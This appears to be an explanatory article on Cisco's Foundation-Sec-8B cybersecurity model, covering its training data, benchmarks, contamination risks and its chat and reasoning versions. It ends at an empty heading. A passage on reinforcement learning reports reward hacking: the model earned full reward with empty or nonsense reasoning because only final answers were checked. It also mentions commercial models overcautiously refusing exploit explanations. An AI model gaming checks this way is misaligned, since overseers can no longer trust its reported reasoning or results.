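# Foundation-Sec-8B: Cisco's open-weight language model for cybersecurity

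## The base model: who built it and what it was trained on

Foundation-Sec-8B is a large language model for cybersecurity. Foundation AI, a group at the networking company Cisco, released it on 28 April 2025. The group started from Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, and trained it further on about five billion tokens of security text. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, often a word or part of one. The "8B" stands for eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model this size can run on a laptop.

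It is a base model, trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests. A user gets an answer by writing the start of a document that the answer would complete. For example, the model card for *Foundation-Sec-8B-Q8_0-GGUF*, Foundation AI's compressed copy of the model, gives a sample prompt that lists five well-known software flaws with the type of weakness behind each. The prompt then describes a sixth flaw and ends with "The CWE is" for the model to complete.

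That prompt relies on two public catalogues. A CVE is an entry in the catalogue of specific known software vulnerabilities. A CWE is a numbered type of weakness, which many CVEs can share. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a CVE entry describes how an attacker can insert database commands into a program called Novel-Plus, and the matching type is CWE-89, SQL injection. A third catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, covers the tactics and techniques that attackers use, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory.

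Foundation AI grew out of Robust Intelligence, a company Cisco acquired in 2024 that had tools for automated attacks on AI models. Yaron Singer, a co-founder of Robust Intelligence, leads the group, according to Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025). Cisco announced the group and the model together at the RSAC security conference, and said the team had already been working for six months. Cisco engineers Maggi and Gioia (2026), in *AI-Powered SOC*, date the group's founding to March 2025, so the work seems to have begun before the group formally existed.

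### Cisco's reasons for building it

Security teams often cannot send their data to an outside company, and much of Cisco's case is that many of them must run AI models inside their own secure environments. Open weights make this possible because the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, though the training data and code can stay private. A team can then run the model on its own servers or on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. The model's small size also helps, since it needs about 16 GB of memory in its original form and about 8.5 GB in the compressed copy that Foundation AI offers.

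Control is another reason. In the launch post, Cisco suggested that organisations train the model further on their own telemetry, detection rules and threat intelligence. Some closed models also allow further training, but Cisco listed high costs, limited control and barriers to deployment as drawbacks. A provider can also retire a closed model after a customer has built on it.

Kassianik and colleagues list "restrictive safety guardrails from commercial providers" first among the barriers that keep security professionals from using the leading commercial models. A request to explain how an exploit works looks much the same from an analyst as from an intruder, so a cautious model may refuse both. They do not measure how often such refusals happen. They mention in passing that serious attackers have the means to train their own models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical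 Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) repeats the complaint about guardrails for the chat version.

The last reason is the shortage of text. Kassianik and colleagues write that developers who adapt a model to a new field often use tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while earlier security models had typically used fewer than two billion. The gap to the nearest rival may be narrower than this suggests, since *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a competing security model, puts the Primus corpus of the security company Trend Micro at 2.75 billion. Cisco attributed the shortage to the fact that real security incidents are infrequent, sensitive, often undisclosed and hard to label. Crawling the public web does little to fix this, because it collects what people have published about security and misses the private records of actual break-ins.

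According to the technical report, Foundation AI made the model by continued pretraining, which means it took a finished general model and continued the same next-word training on cybersecurity text. Foundation AI built the dataset from scratch, but the model's architecture and general command of language came from Meta. This process is closer to a retrofit, which contradicts Cisco's claims in its launch post that the model "isn't a general-purpose model retrofitted for security" and that the company designed it "from the ground up".

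### Collecting and filtering the text

Kassianik and colleagues ran a wide web crawl and a set of custom scrapers. The crawler started from a list of security websites. It stored each page and queued its links, with a preference for exploring one site before moving to the next. To keep the crawl on topic, it took links only from pages that passed a relevance test. The custom scrapers covered sites that the team already knew to be good or that an ordinary crawler has trouble reaching.

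Maggi and Gioia put the scale at over 160 million domains and 60 large security sources. Besides the three catalogues, the sources they name include GitHub's security advisories, incident-response guides from the US standards agency NIST, documentation for cloud platforms, research papers, open textbooks, and rules such as the American health-privacy law HIPAA. Cisco also mentions threat intelligence reports and red team playbooks. A red team attacks its own organisation to test it, so the corpus contains instruction in attack as well as defence.

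The raw data came to more than 4 TiB, which the team's pipeline cut to just under 25 GiB of clean text, or about 0.6%. Part of the reduction came from stripping out layout code, which makes up most of a typical web page, and converting the remaining text to Markdown, a simple text format. The pipeline also discarded about 90% of the files.

Kassianik and colleagues decided against picking the security pages out of a public collection such as FineWeb, a very large body of web text that the company Hugging Face had already cleaned. That would have been less work, but the cleaning removes some of the text they most wanted. FineWeb keeps a page only if an automatic language detector gives it a score of at least 0.65 for being English. The report gives the example of a page that analysts would look up but that scores below 0.65, the entry for CVE-2016-6335, a flaw in MediaWiki, the software behind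 Wikipedia. One sentence of the entry explains that certain old versions handle part of a page wrongly, which lets a remote attacker obtain sensitive information. Nearly everything else is timestamps, version numbers, Debian package names and web addresses.

The team checked its own filters for the same fault. It had a leading language model mark 1,000 random documents from the raw data as acceptable or not, for both writing quality and relevance to security. It then ran each filter separately on the same documents and compared the results. Some filters removed pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases. A well-known filtering system rejects an ATT&CK page that explains how intruders search a Linux machine's memory for passwords and how defenders can detect this. The page is full of file paths and includes a search command. After these tests, the team dropped most of its rule-based quality filters.

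The first relevance filter was a list of about 800 security terms and acronyms, and it passed any document that contained at least one of them. Such a filter misses few relevant documents but lets in many unrelated ones. The team therefore trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half of them relevant and half not. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, labeled the documents.

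On documents that the team had held back from training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924, well above the keyword list. F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the documents a filter accepts that really are relevant, and recall (R) is the share of the relevant documents that it accepts. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the result is high only when both are high.

It is harder to tell how clean this left the corpus. If Gemini also labeled the test documents, the score measures agreement with Gemini and does not count Gemini's own mistakes. Precision also depends on how many of the documents are relevant. Suppose that precision and recall were both 0.924 on a test set split evenly between relevant and irrelevant documents. The classifier would then be accepting about 7.6% of irrelevant documents. In a batch where only one document in ten concerned security,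 the same error rates would lower precision to about 57%. The real share should have been higher than that because the crawler favored security sites, but Kassianik and colleagues do not report how much of the final corpus is off topic.

Before training, the team removed repeated paragraphs with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen. The filter can occasionally flag new text as a repeat, but it never misses a repeat of text it has recorded, and it needs far less memory than a full list. The team also filtered out personal information. Finally, it gave extra weight to good material on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures by including it more often. The resulting dataset had 5.1 billion tokens, with 99% used for training and 1% for testing.

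### Training, and a disagreement over the number of tokens

Continued pretraining uses unlabelled text and has the same objective as the original training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. In symbols, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens).

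Kassianik and colleagues packed the documents into sequences of 4,096 tokens, joining short ones to avoid wasting space. At that length, the training set comes to roughly 1.2 million sequences. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser that sets the size of each parameter's adjustments from that parameter's recent history. They also used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the adjustments along a smooth curve during training. They trained the model on a cluster of several machines.

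The report gives few other details of the training run, so another laboratory could follow the general method but could not reproduce the model. It omits the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data, the hardware and the training time. It also gives no breakdown of the corpus by source and no figure for the extra weight on attacker techniques. It does not mention mixing in general text, a common way to keep a model from forgetting what it knew, or searching the corpus for questions from the benchmarks later used to test the model.

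Even the size of the corpus is uncertain. The 5.1 billion figure comes from the base model's own report and also appears in FriendliAI's copy of the model card, *Foundation-Sec-8B*. Maggi and Gioia put it at 7 billion. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, put it at 8 billion for what they describe as the same base model. They give that number in the introduction and again when describing their method, without explaining it either time.

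Repeated passes over the data would not explain the figures of 7 and 8 billion tokens, since two passes over 5.1 billion would make 10.2 billion. A later, larger training run is possible, but the official cards of the chat and reasoning versions still list the base model's data cutoff of 10 April 2025, which suggests that the corpus had not grown with newer material. The 7 billion may be a count from before duplicates were removed, since 25 GiB of text, at about four characters per token, comes to a little under 7 billion tokens. This is a guess, and it does not explain the 8 billion, which could be a slip for the number of parameters. The 5.1 billion is the safest figure to use because the people who assembled the data give it in the document describing how they did so.

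Cisco called the data "publicly-available" at the launch, while Yang and colleagues call it "proprietary". These descriptions can both be true, because the pages were public and the cleaned collection that Foundation AI made from them belongs to Cisco.

### What Cisco released

Cisco published the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, but not the training dataset. *RedSage*, a paper from January 2026, lists the dataset as still closed.

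Foundation AI states the licence differently for different versions. For the base model, the card of the compressed copy and a reproduction of the original card, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025), both name Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. The cards of the later versions, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* and *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, name no licence and refer the reader to a separate notice file.

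| Version | Release date | Licence on the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 28 April 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 1 August 2025 | "See NOTICE.md" |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 28 January 2026 | "See NOTICE.md" |

Cisco told users they could download the reasoning version's weights with "no commercial agreement required". But Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 also affects all three. It lets others build on the model and distribute the result if they display the words "Built with Llama", begin the new model's name with "Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The naming rule would explain why the base model's full title is Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-base-8B. Apache 2.0 has no comparable limits on use, and the compressed copy's card lists Apache 2.0 without mentioning Meta's conditions. A company planning a product on the base model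 would do well to read both licences.

At the launch, Cisco also planned to open-source the training pipeline "in the near future". Foundation AI has since released a cookbook of deployment guides and examples, and FAITH, the code Yang and colleagues used to run their security benchmarks. Neither is the pipeline that collected the data and trained the base model. Repeating the training would require both that pipeline and the corpus.

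## The base model's benchmark results

Kassianik and colleagues tested Foundation-Sec-8B on four sets of security questions and one set on general knowledge. The most informative comparison is with Llama 3.1 8B, because it has the same size and design and lacks only the extra training on security text.

### The four security tests

Two of the tests come from CTIBench, a benchmark for cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology published it in June 2024. Its multiple-choice part, CTIBench-MCQA, has 2,500 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 0.25. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers checked them by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Academics Develop Testing Benchmark for LLMs in Cyber Threat Intelligence*. The magazine counts 1,578 questions from MITRE and 750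 from the CWE catalogue, or 93% of the total. Foundation AI trained the model on much of the same material.

In the other part, CTIBench-RCM (root cause mapping), the model reads the description of a CVE and has to name the underlying CWE. This part has 1,000 items, according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight security benchmarks.

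CyberMetric-500 is a multiple-choice test that GPT-3.5 generated from standards, research papers and books. Human experts spent over 200 hours checking it. Larger versions exist, but Kassianik and colleagues avoided them because humans had not checked the additional questions.

SecBench, a benchmark from December 2024, includes many questions that security experts wrote for a contest. Kassianik and colleagues used the English part and reported 600 questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues reported 595, and an audit by Berriche and colleagues found 661 in the public release. The audit also classed more than 95% of the questions in both CyberMetric and SecBench as recall of facts, with very little analysis.

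A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so Kassianik and colleagues used only questions with one short answer, which ruled out the rest of CTIBench. They left out tests of attack capability because they wanted to measure knowledge. They also rejected SecEval, another multiple-choice set, because models of very different strength score almost the same on it (86% for Llama 3.1 8B and 90% for GPT-4).

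### One question, from prompt to score

One of the RCM items describes an SQL injection vulnerability in Novel-Plus version 4.3.0-RC1 and earlier. An attacker can exploit it by sending crafted "offset", "limit" and "sort" values to a page that handles user feedback. The flaw maps to CWE-89.

The prompt opens with a sentence asking for the right CWE. It then follows the same pattern as the sample on the model card, with five solved examples before the unsolved one. A script searches the model's continuation for "CWE-" followed by digits, and the model scores a point only if the number is CWE-89.

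This item is easy because the description names the type of flaw. The report also gives a harder example, a stack overflow in a Tenda router. The CWE catalogue has an entry for stack-based buffer overflows, CWE-121, and a broader one for any write outside the intended memory, CWE-787. Both describe the error, but only the one recorded for the CVE is scored as correct. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts which entry the people who label CVEs usually choose, as well as how well it identifies the flaw.

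Kassianik and colleagues ran each test ten times and averaged the share of correct answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.3. At 0 the model always chooses the most probable token. Each run used newly drawn worked examples, taken from the test sets themselves because none of the security benchmarks has separate practice questions.

### The scores

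| Model | CTIBench-MCQA | CTIBench-RCM | CyberMetric-500 | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0.662 | 0.720 | 0.848 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.848 | 0.735 |
| Primus-Seed-8B | 0.660 | 0.622 | 0.853 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.918 | 0.832 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.670 | 0.659 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| Sec-Gemini | 0.863 | 0.861 | not reported | not reported |

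These were the comparisons of April 2025, and much stronger general models have appeared since.

The extra training raised the RCM score by 9.0 points and the MCQA score by 3.9. It made no difference on CyberMetric, and the SecBench score fell by 1.2 points. The model also lost some general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from law to physics, fell from 0.617 to 0.593. At the launch, Cisco described the model as "on par with Llama models" on this test. The drop is small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 2.4 points on a test of about 14,000 questions.

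Primus-Seed-8B, which Trend Micro also made from Llama 3.1 8B, does as well as Foundation-Sec-8B on MCQA. It scores slightly below Llama on RCM, however, so Foundation-Sec-8B stands out among models of its size on RCM rather than MCQA.

Foundation-Sec-8B's 6.1-point lead over GPT-4o-mini on RCM is harder to interpret because the two models were tested under different conditions. Kassianik and colleagues gave chat models, including GPT-4o-mini, the question with brief instructions and no worked examples. This difference in prompting may have a large effect on scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.709 on RCM as a base model with five examples, but its chat version scored 0.623 when Weerawardhena and colleagues later tested it without examples. Chat training could account for some of that 8.6-point drop, but the drop is larger than Foundation-Sec-8B's whole lead over GPT-4o-mini.

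Sec-Gemini, Google's security model, scored 20 points higher than Foundation-Sec-8B on MCQA and 14 points higher on RCM. Sec-Gemini was a closed preview with access to live threat intelligence, while Foundation-Sec-8B relied only on its parameters and the prompt.

### The claim to match a model nearly ten times larger

In its launch post, Cisco called the results "comparable with models nearly 10x larger". The larger model is Llama 3.1 70B, which has 8.75 times as many parameters. On RCM, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 1.1 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B.

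Part of any such gap is luck in the choice of questions. The 1,000 RCM items are a sample of all the CVEs that the researchers might have picked, and another thousand would have given a slightly different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual size of this sampling error (the standard error) is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.720 × 0.280 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. The ten runs do not reduce it, since they all use the same thousand items. The larger model's score has an error of the same size, and the error of the gap between them combines the two:

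√(0.0142² + 0.0144²) ≈ 0.020

The 1.1-point lead is about half of this 2.0-point error, so it could easily be due to chance. The 9.0-point gain over Llama 3.1 8B is more than four times the corresponding error, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although both answered the same questions. If the models tend to get the same questions right, the true error of the gap is smaller. Even then, a 1.1-point lead would reach twice its error only if one model was right and the other wrong on just 3% or so of the questions, which is unlikely for models so different in size and training.

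On MCQA, Foundation-Sec-8B trailed Llama 3.1 70B by 1.6 points, with an error of about 1.3, so the results on the two CTIBench tests are consistent with a tie. Llama 3.1 70B was clearly ahead on the other two tests, by 7.0 points on CyberMetric (error about 2.0) and 10.9 on SecBench (error about 2.4). The table in the launch post had only the CTIBench results. In a later post, Cisco wrote that the model "matches or outperforms models like Llama 3.1 70B on real-world cybersecurity benchmarks", and again omitted CyberMetric and SecBench.

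This uneven profile is unusual. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 23 security tasks and found that a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, so a model that was good at one task was generally good at the rest. Foundation-Sec-8B matches CVEs to CWEs about as well as a far larger model, but performs about the same as its parent on broader security questions. The training seems to have taught it a particular body of knowledge more than it improved its general security ability.

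### Why the launch post had higher scores

The launch post and the technical report give different scores for the same models on the same two tests. Kassianik and colleagues also ran the tests at temperature 0, which produced a third set of scores.

| Test and model | Report, temperature 0.3 | Report, temperature 0 | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2 | 67.6 | 67.39 |
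| MCQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3 | 64.1 | 64.14 |
| MCQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 68.9 | 68.23 |
| RCM, Foundation-Sec-8B | 72.0 | 72.4 | 75.26 |
| RCM, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 63.6 | 66.43 |
| RCM, Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9 | 71.0 | 72.66 |

Temperature does not explain the difference. The launch figures for RCM are higher than both sets in the report, and Cisco's original model card lists them as results at temperature 0.3 with five examples in the prompt. QuantFactory's *Foundation-Sec-8B-GGUF*, a third-party copy of the model, reproduces that card. The card also gives RCM's size as "900+" examples instead of 1,000, which is the best clue to the cause of the difference.

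Some answers may therefore have dropped out of the count. Berriche and colleagues found that CTIBench's own scoring for RCM ignores any answer it cannot parse. In an extreme case, Google's Gemma 4 gave two parseable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and scored 100%. If Foundation-Sec-8B got 720 items right, a score of 75.26% would mean about 957 answers counted. The same calculation gives about 948 for Llama 3.1 8B and 976 for the 70B model. All three totals fit "900+".

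This is only a guess, and there is evidence against it. Kassianik and colleagues report that base models almost never gave badly formatted answers to the multiple-choice questions. The launch post's MCQA scores are also higher, and the card has the full 2,500 questions for that benchmark. An earlier round of testing with slightly different prompts or items could explain both differences. The report's figures are better to use because its method is documented. The choice matters little for the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, since even the launch post's RCM lead of 2.6 points is only 1.3 times its error.

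### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score means less if the questions appeared in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Security models are especially at risk. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training another security model, warns that security benchmarks often take their questions from the same public records that go into training corpora. The paper describes searching its own data for overlap with the tests and removing about 3.8% of the samples.

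Weerawardhena and colleagues looked for contamination in several public datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. They searched for exact copies of test items, shared runs of words, and passages with a similar meaning, and had a language model check the last group. Primus-Reasoning, part of Trend Micro's Primus collection, stood out because it overlapped with 75% to 92% of the RCM items and 10% to 33% of the MCQA items, depending on the method.

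Trend Micro disclosed that it built Primus-Reasoning from CTIBench tasks, so a high CTIBench-RCM score from any model trained on that dataset is weak evidence of skill. *Primus* (2025), the company's paper on its datasets and models, also uses CTIBench as one of its seven benchmarks.

That audit did not cover Foundation-Sec-8B's training corpus, and Kassianik and colleagues describe no such search of it. Nothing in their report suggests that they used Primus-Reasoning, but RCM items could have entered the corpus in other ways.

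As a safeguard, *CTIBench* (2024) took its RCM items from CVEs published in 2024, after the training data of the models it tested had ended. By Foundation AI's data cutoff of 10 April 2025, those CVEs and CTIBench itself had been public for months. Foundation AI's corpus included CVE entries, but the MediaWiki entry that Kassianik and colleagues reproduce has a description and no CWE. An entry like that would contain the question but not the answer, while a copy of CTIBench would contain both.

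Memorising about a quarter of the answers would account for the model's entire gain over Llama 3.1 8B on RCM. If the model were no better than Llama at working out an answer, but had memorised the answers to a random share m of the items, it would score 0.63 + 0.37m, which reaches 0.72 when m is about 0.24.

The gains may also reflect what the training was meant to teach. A model that has read thousands of CVE entries and the whole CWE catalogue should get better at connecting them. The largest gain came on the test closest to the training data, which fits both explanations. Testing the model on vulnerabilities published after the data cutoff would distinguish between the two, and Yang and colleagues later used an in-house test of that kind, called CWE Prediction, for the reasoning version.

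### What the tests leave out

Weerawardhena and colleagues also sorted the questions in the common security benchmarks by topic. They found that application security, which covers flaws in software, was heavily over-represented, above all in CTIBench. Security operations, the work of monitoring systems and investigating alerts, had too few questions. (They contradict themselves on cloud security, which their text calls under-represented and a caption seems to call over-represented.)

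The RCM gain is in the over-represented topic. It is useful evidence for a team that wants to sort newly reported software flaws by type. Cisco's first suggested use for the model was triaging alerts and summarising incidents, but none of the four tests covers either task.

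## The chat and reasoning versions

Foundation AI made two more models from Foundation-Sec-8B. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct answers questions in a chat. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning also writes out its working before it answers.

### The chat version

Weerawardhena and colleagues first trained Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, which uses prompts paired with the desired answers. They then used direct preference optimisation, which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The team relied on synthetic data, which it graded for difficulty, checked automatically and filtered for quality. People also tested the model's answers over several rounds, and the team used the results to improve the preference data.

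At this stage, the team relied on the security knowledge already in the base model rather than teaching it new facts, because earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning on new facts makes a model more likely to state falsehoods. The team had also noticed that large amounts of security data made its knowledge tests less useful for choosing between candidate models.

| Test | Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
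|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | 0.692 | 0.558 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | 0.644 | 0.617 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| SecBench | 0.685 | 0.723 |
| SecEval | 0.833 | 0.855 |

Like the base model, Instruct shows a large gain in matching CVEs to CWEs but none on broad security questions. It scored 60.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, below Llama's 67.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own, Instruct won 35.5% of comparisons and Llama won 24.5%.

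GPT-4o-mini is a fairer comparison for Instruct than for the base model, because Instruct is also a chat model. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.655 on RCM, 3.7 points below Instruct. The standard error of that gap is about 2.1 points, so Instruct's lead is probably real.

### From announcement to release

Cisco announced the reasoning version nine months before releasing it. In a press release dated 28 April 2025, Cisco (2025) promoted "the first reasoning model built to enhance security applications". In a blog post at the same launch, Cisco promised the model for later that summer and claimed that it outperformed state-of-the-art models "three orders of magnitude larger", which would mean models with about eight trillion parameters. Cisco named no such model and gave no scores.

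Cisco began a private preview in June, which Converge Digest's *Cisco Unveils Security-Tuned Reasoning LLM for Cyber Defense* (2025) reported on the 9th. In the preview post, Cisco reduced the claim to "orders of magnitude larger" and again promised a public release that summer. It also described the base model as a general-purpose model "retrofitted for security", a description it had rejected in April.

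The model was not released that summer. Its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, lists November 2025 as the release date, so the team may have been aiming for that month. Foundation AI's model card gives the actual date as 28 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco Foundation AI debuts agentic security tools to protect autonomous AI systems* (2026) covered the launch a day later.

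By then Cisco had stopped citing the size ratio. Yang and colleagues' results don't support a factor of a thousand. The largest model of known size they tested against, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, has 15 times as many parameters as the reasoning model, which beat it on RCM by 75.3% to 71.2%. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison.

### Learning to write out the reasoning

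Cisco described the reasoning version as an extension of Instruct in its release post. Yang and colleagues report that they instead started from the base model, so that it would learn from the start to write its reasoning between two markers before answering.

The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning on about two million synthetic examples, which an automated agent produced with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter of the examples concerned security, including questions about CVEs, CWEs and ATT&CK. Mathematics and programming made up about a third, and the rest covered chat, instruction following, science and safety. The team made three passes over the data.

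The reasoning model therefore saw more than half a million security examples after its base training, whereas Instruct's developers deliberately withheld such material. Yang and colleagues do not explain the change or report checking the examples for benchmark questions. The difference also makes the two versions harder to compare, because the reasoning model could do better simply because it had more security training.

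### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

The second stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This method suits tasks with a definite answer, such as a CWE number or the result of a sum. The prompts covered instruction following, security and mathematics. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise.

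The team used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that two of the five answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4. The population standard deviation is

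√((2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 5) = √0.24 ≈ 0.49

Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 ≈ +1.22, and each wrong one has −0.4 / 0.49 ≈ −0.82. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong answers, in proportion to these advantages.

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one answer in five is correct, its advantage is +2.0 and the others have −0.5 each. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The model therefore learns most from problems it solves some of the time.

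The team also added a penalty, with a weight of 0.02, that grows as the new model's token probabilities move away from the stage-one model's (measured by KL divergence). The team set the learning rate to one-twentieth of the stage-one rate. Both choices help keep the model from losing other abilities while it learns to pass the checks.

### Gibberish and empty reasoning

Yang and colleagues describe two ways this training went wrong. On tasks where the model was weak, it often produced very long answers full of gibberish and repeated words. The team had tried averaging the training loss over all tokens in a batch, which gives long answers more influence. For example, if a batch held a sensible answer of 200 tokens and a gibberish answer of 3,800, the gibberish would have 95% of the weight.

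GRPO's original method solved this. It averages over the tokens within each answer and then across the answers, so the two in the example would count equally. A variant called Dr. GRPO also kept training stable, but equal weighting cannot be the reason there. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number instead of the answer's length, so long answers still count for more. The team does not say which of these methods it used for the released model.

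The other problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model gave correct final answers but left the reasoning empty or filled it with nonsense. It could write just "No" as its reasoning for every prompt. These responses received the full reward because the checking program evaluated only the final answer.

The averaging method may have made this more likely. An advantage of 1.22 gives each token about 0.024 when spread over a correct answer of 50 tokens, but only about 0.0024 over 500 tokens, so short correct answers get a stronger push per token. Yang and colleagues also blame a bias towards short answers, but their explanation is confused. They write that the loss falls as answers get longer, which would encourage long answers.

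To fix this, they added a format penalty. A program checks that the reasoning markers are present and that the text between them is not too short or repetitive. This stopped the model from skipping its reasoning, but the program does not check whether the reasoning is right or whether the answer depends on it.

Cisco presents the written reasoning as a way for analysts to check the model's conclusions. But in the failed training runs, the model could often get the right answer with no visible reasoning, so a plausible explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yang and colleagues report no test of this, such as changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

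### Cisco's results for the reasoning version

Yang and colleagues ran ten security tests, five times each. The table gives percentage scores for eight of them. In CTIBench-ATE, which has only 60 items, the model reads a description of an attack and names the ATT&CK techniques in it.

| Test | Reasoning | Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
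| CTIBench-RCM | 75.3 | 70.4 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| CWE-Prediction | 70.4 | 61.6 | 47.3 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | 69.1 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 69.2 | 81.9 |
| CTIBench-ATE | 49.1 | 35.8 | 13.2 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| CTI-Reasoning | 41.1 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| CyberMetric-2000 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| SecBench | 72.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| SecEval | 84.8 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |

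The RCM score was the highest in the comparison. Its lead over GPT-5 is 2.5 points with a standard error of about 2.0, so it could be due to chance. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models. On CyberMetric and SecBench, the reasoning version still does no better than the ordinary Llama model of its size.

The team also tested the model after the first training stage. It scored 69.5% on RCM, about the same as Instruct, so the extra security examples had not raised that score. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, added 5.8 points on RCM and 9.7 on ATE, but almost nothing on MCQA, CyberMetric or SecBench, which mostly test recall.

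The largest gains were on general tests that require combining facts from several documents, such as HotpotQA, where the score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of better general reasoning, but they also suggest that the low starting score came mainly from a failure to follow instructions. The second explanation seems more likely, because Instruct had scored 58.4% on HotpotQA without reasoning training. Some of the RCM gain may have the same cause, since answers on that test count only if they are on the last line in the required form.

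### Newer vulnerabilities

Some RCM answers may have been in the training data, so Cisco also used CWE-Prediction, an in-house test of the same task. Its 3,000 items cover 263 types of weakness and come from 2025 CVEs and GitHub security advisories from 2024 and 2025.

The dates only partly support Yang and colleagues' description of this data as previously unseen. The 2024 advisories are older than the model's data cutoff of 10 April 2025, as are any CVEs from earlier in 2025. The team does not break down the items or scores by date, so the share of items that is new to the model is unknown.

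The reasoning version's lead over GPT-5 shrinks to 0.3 points on this test, which is effectively a tie. Its lead over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 23.1 points, compared with 22.2 on RCM. If memorised RCM answers explained most of that lead, it should have shrunk on this test, which has fewer old items. This is fairly good evidence that the training taught the model something it can apply to new cases, though a test of only later vulnerabilities would be stronger evidence.

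The model may have learned something quite narrow. The example item that Yang and colleagues print describes a flaw as "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", which is the official title of CWE-79, so the model only has to recall the matching number. A model trained on the CWE catalogue has an obvious advantage on such items, and the team does not report how common they are.

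### Multi-step questions

CTI-Reasoning is the in-house test closest to what Cisco advertised. Expert curators drew its 200 multiple-choice questions from the CWE catalogue and CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns. In one question, a company keeps its mobile devices physically secure, but an attack still induces hardware faults in one of them. The correct answer is that poor electromagnetic protection allowed an attack by signal, which leaves no physical traces.

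The reasoning version scored 41.1%, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 64.3% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 50.7%. Two general models smaller than Llama, Microsoft's Phi-4 (44.4%) and the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 (44.1%), also did slightly better than the reasoning version. With only 200 questions, gaps of about three points could easily be due to chance, but the gap to GPT-5 is nearly five times its standard error.

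There is no sign that reinforcement learning brought the improvement Cisco wanted on this kind of problem. The final version scored 2.9 points lower than the 44.0% the model had reached after stage one, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

In the release post, Cisco nevertheless claimed that the model was "outperforming larger general-purpose models on multi-step analytical tasks". But in the same post's table, GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, scores 43.1% on CTI-Reasoning, two points higher than Cisco's model. The RCM results support the claim better, but matching one flaw to one category is not obviously a multi-step task.

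### Tests by outside researchers

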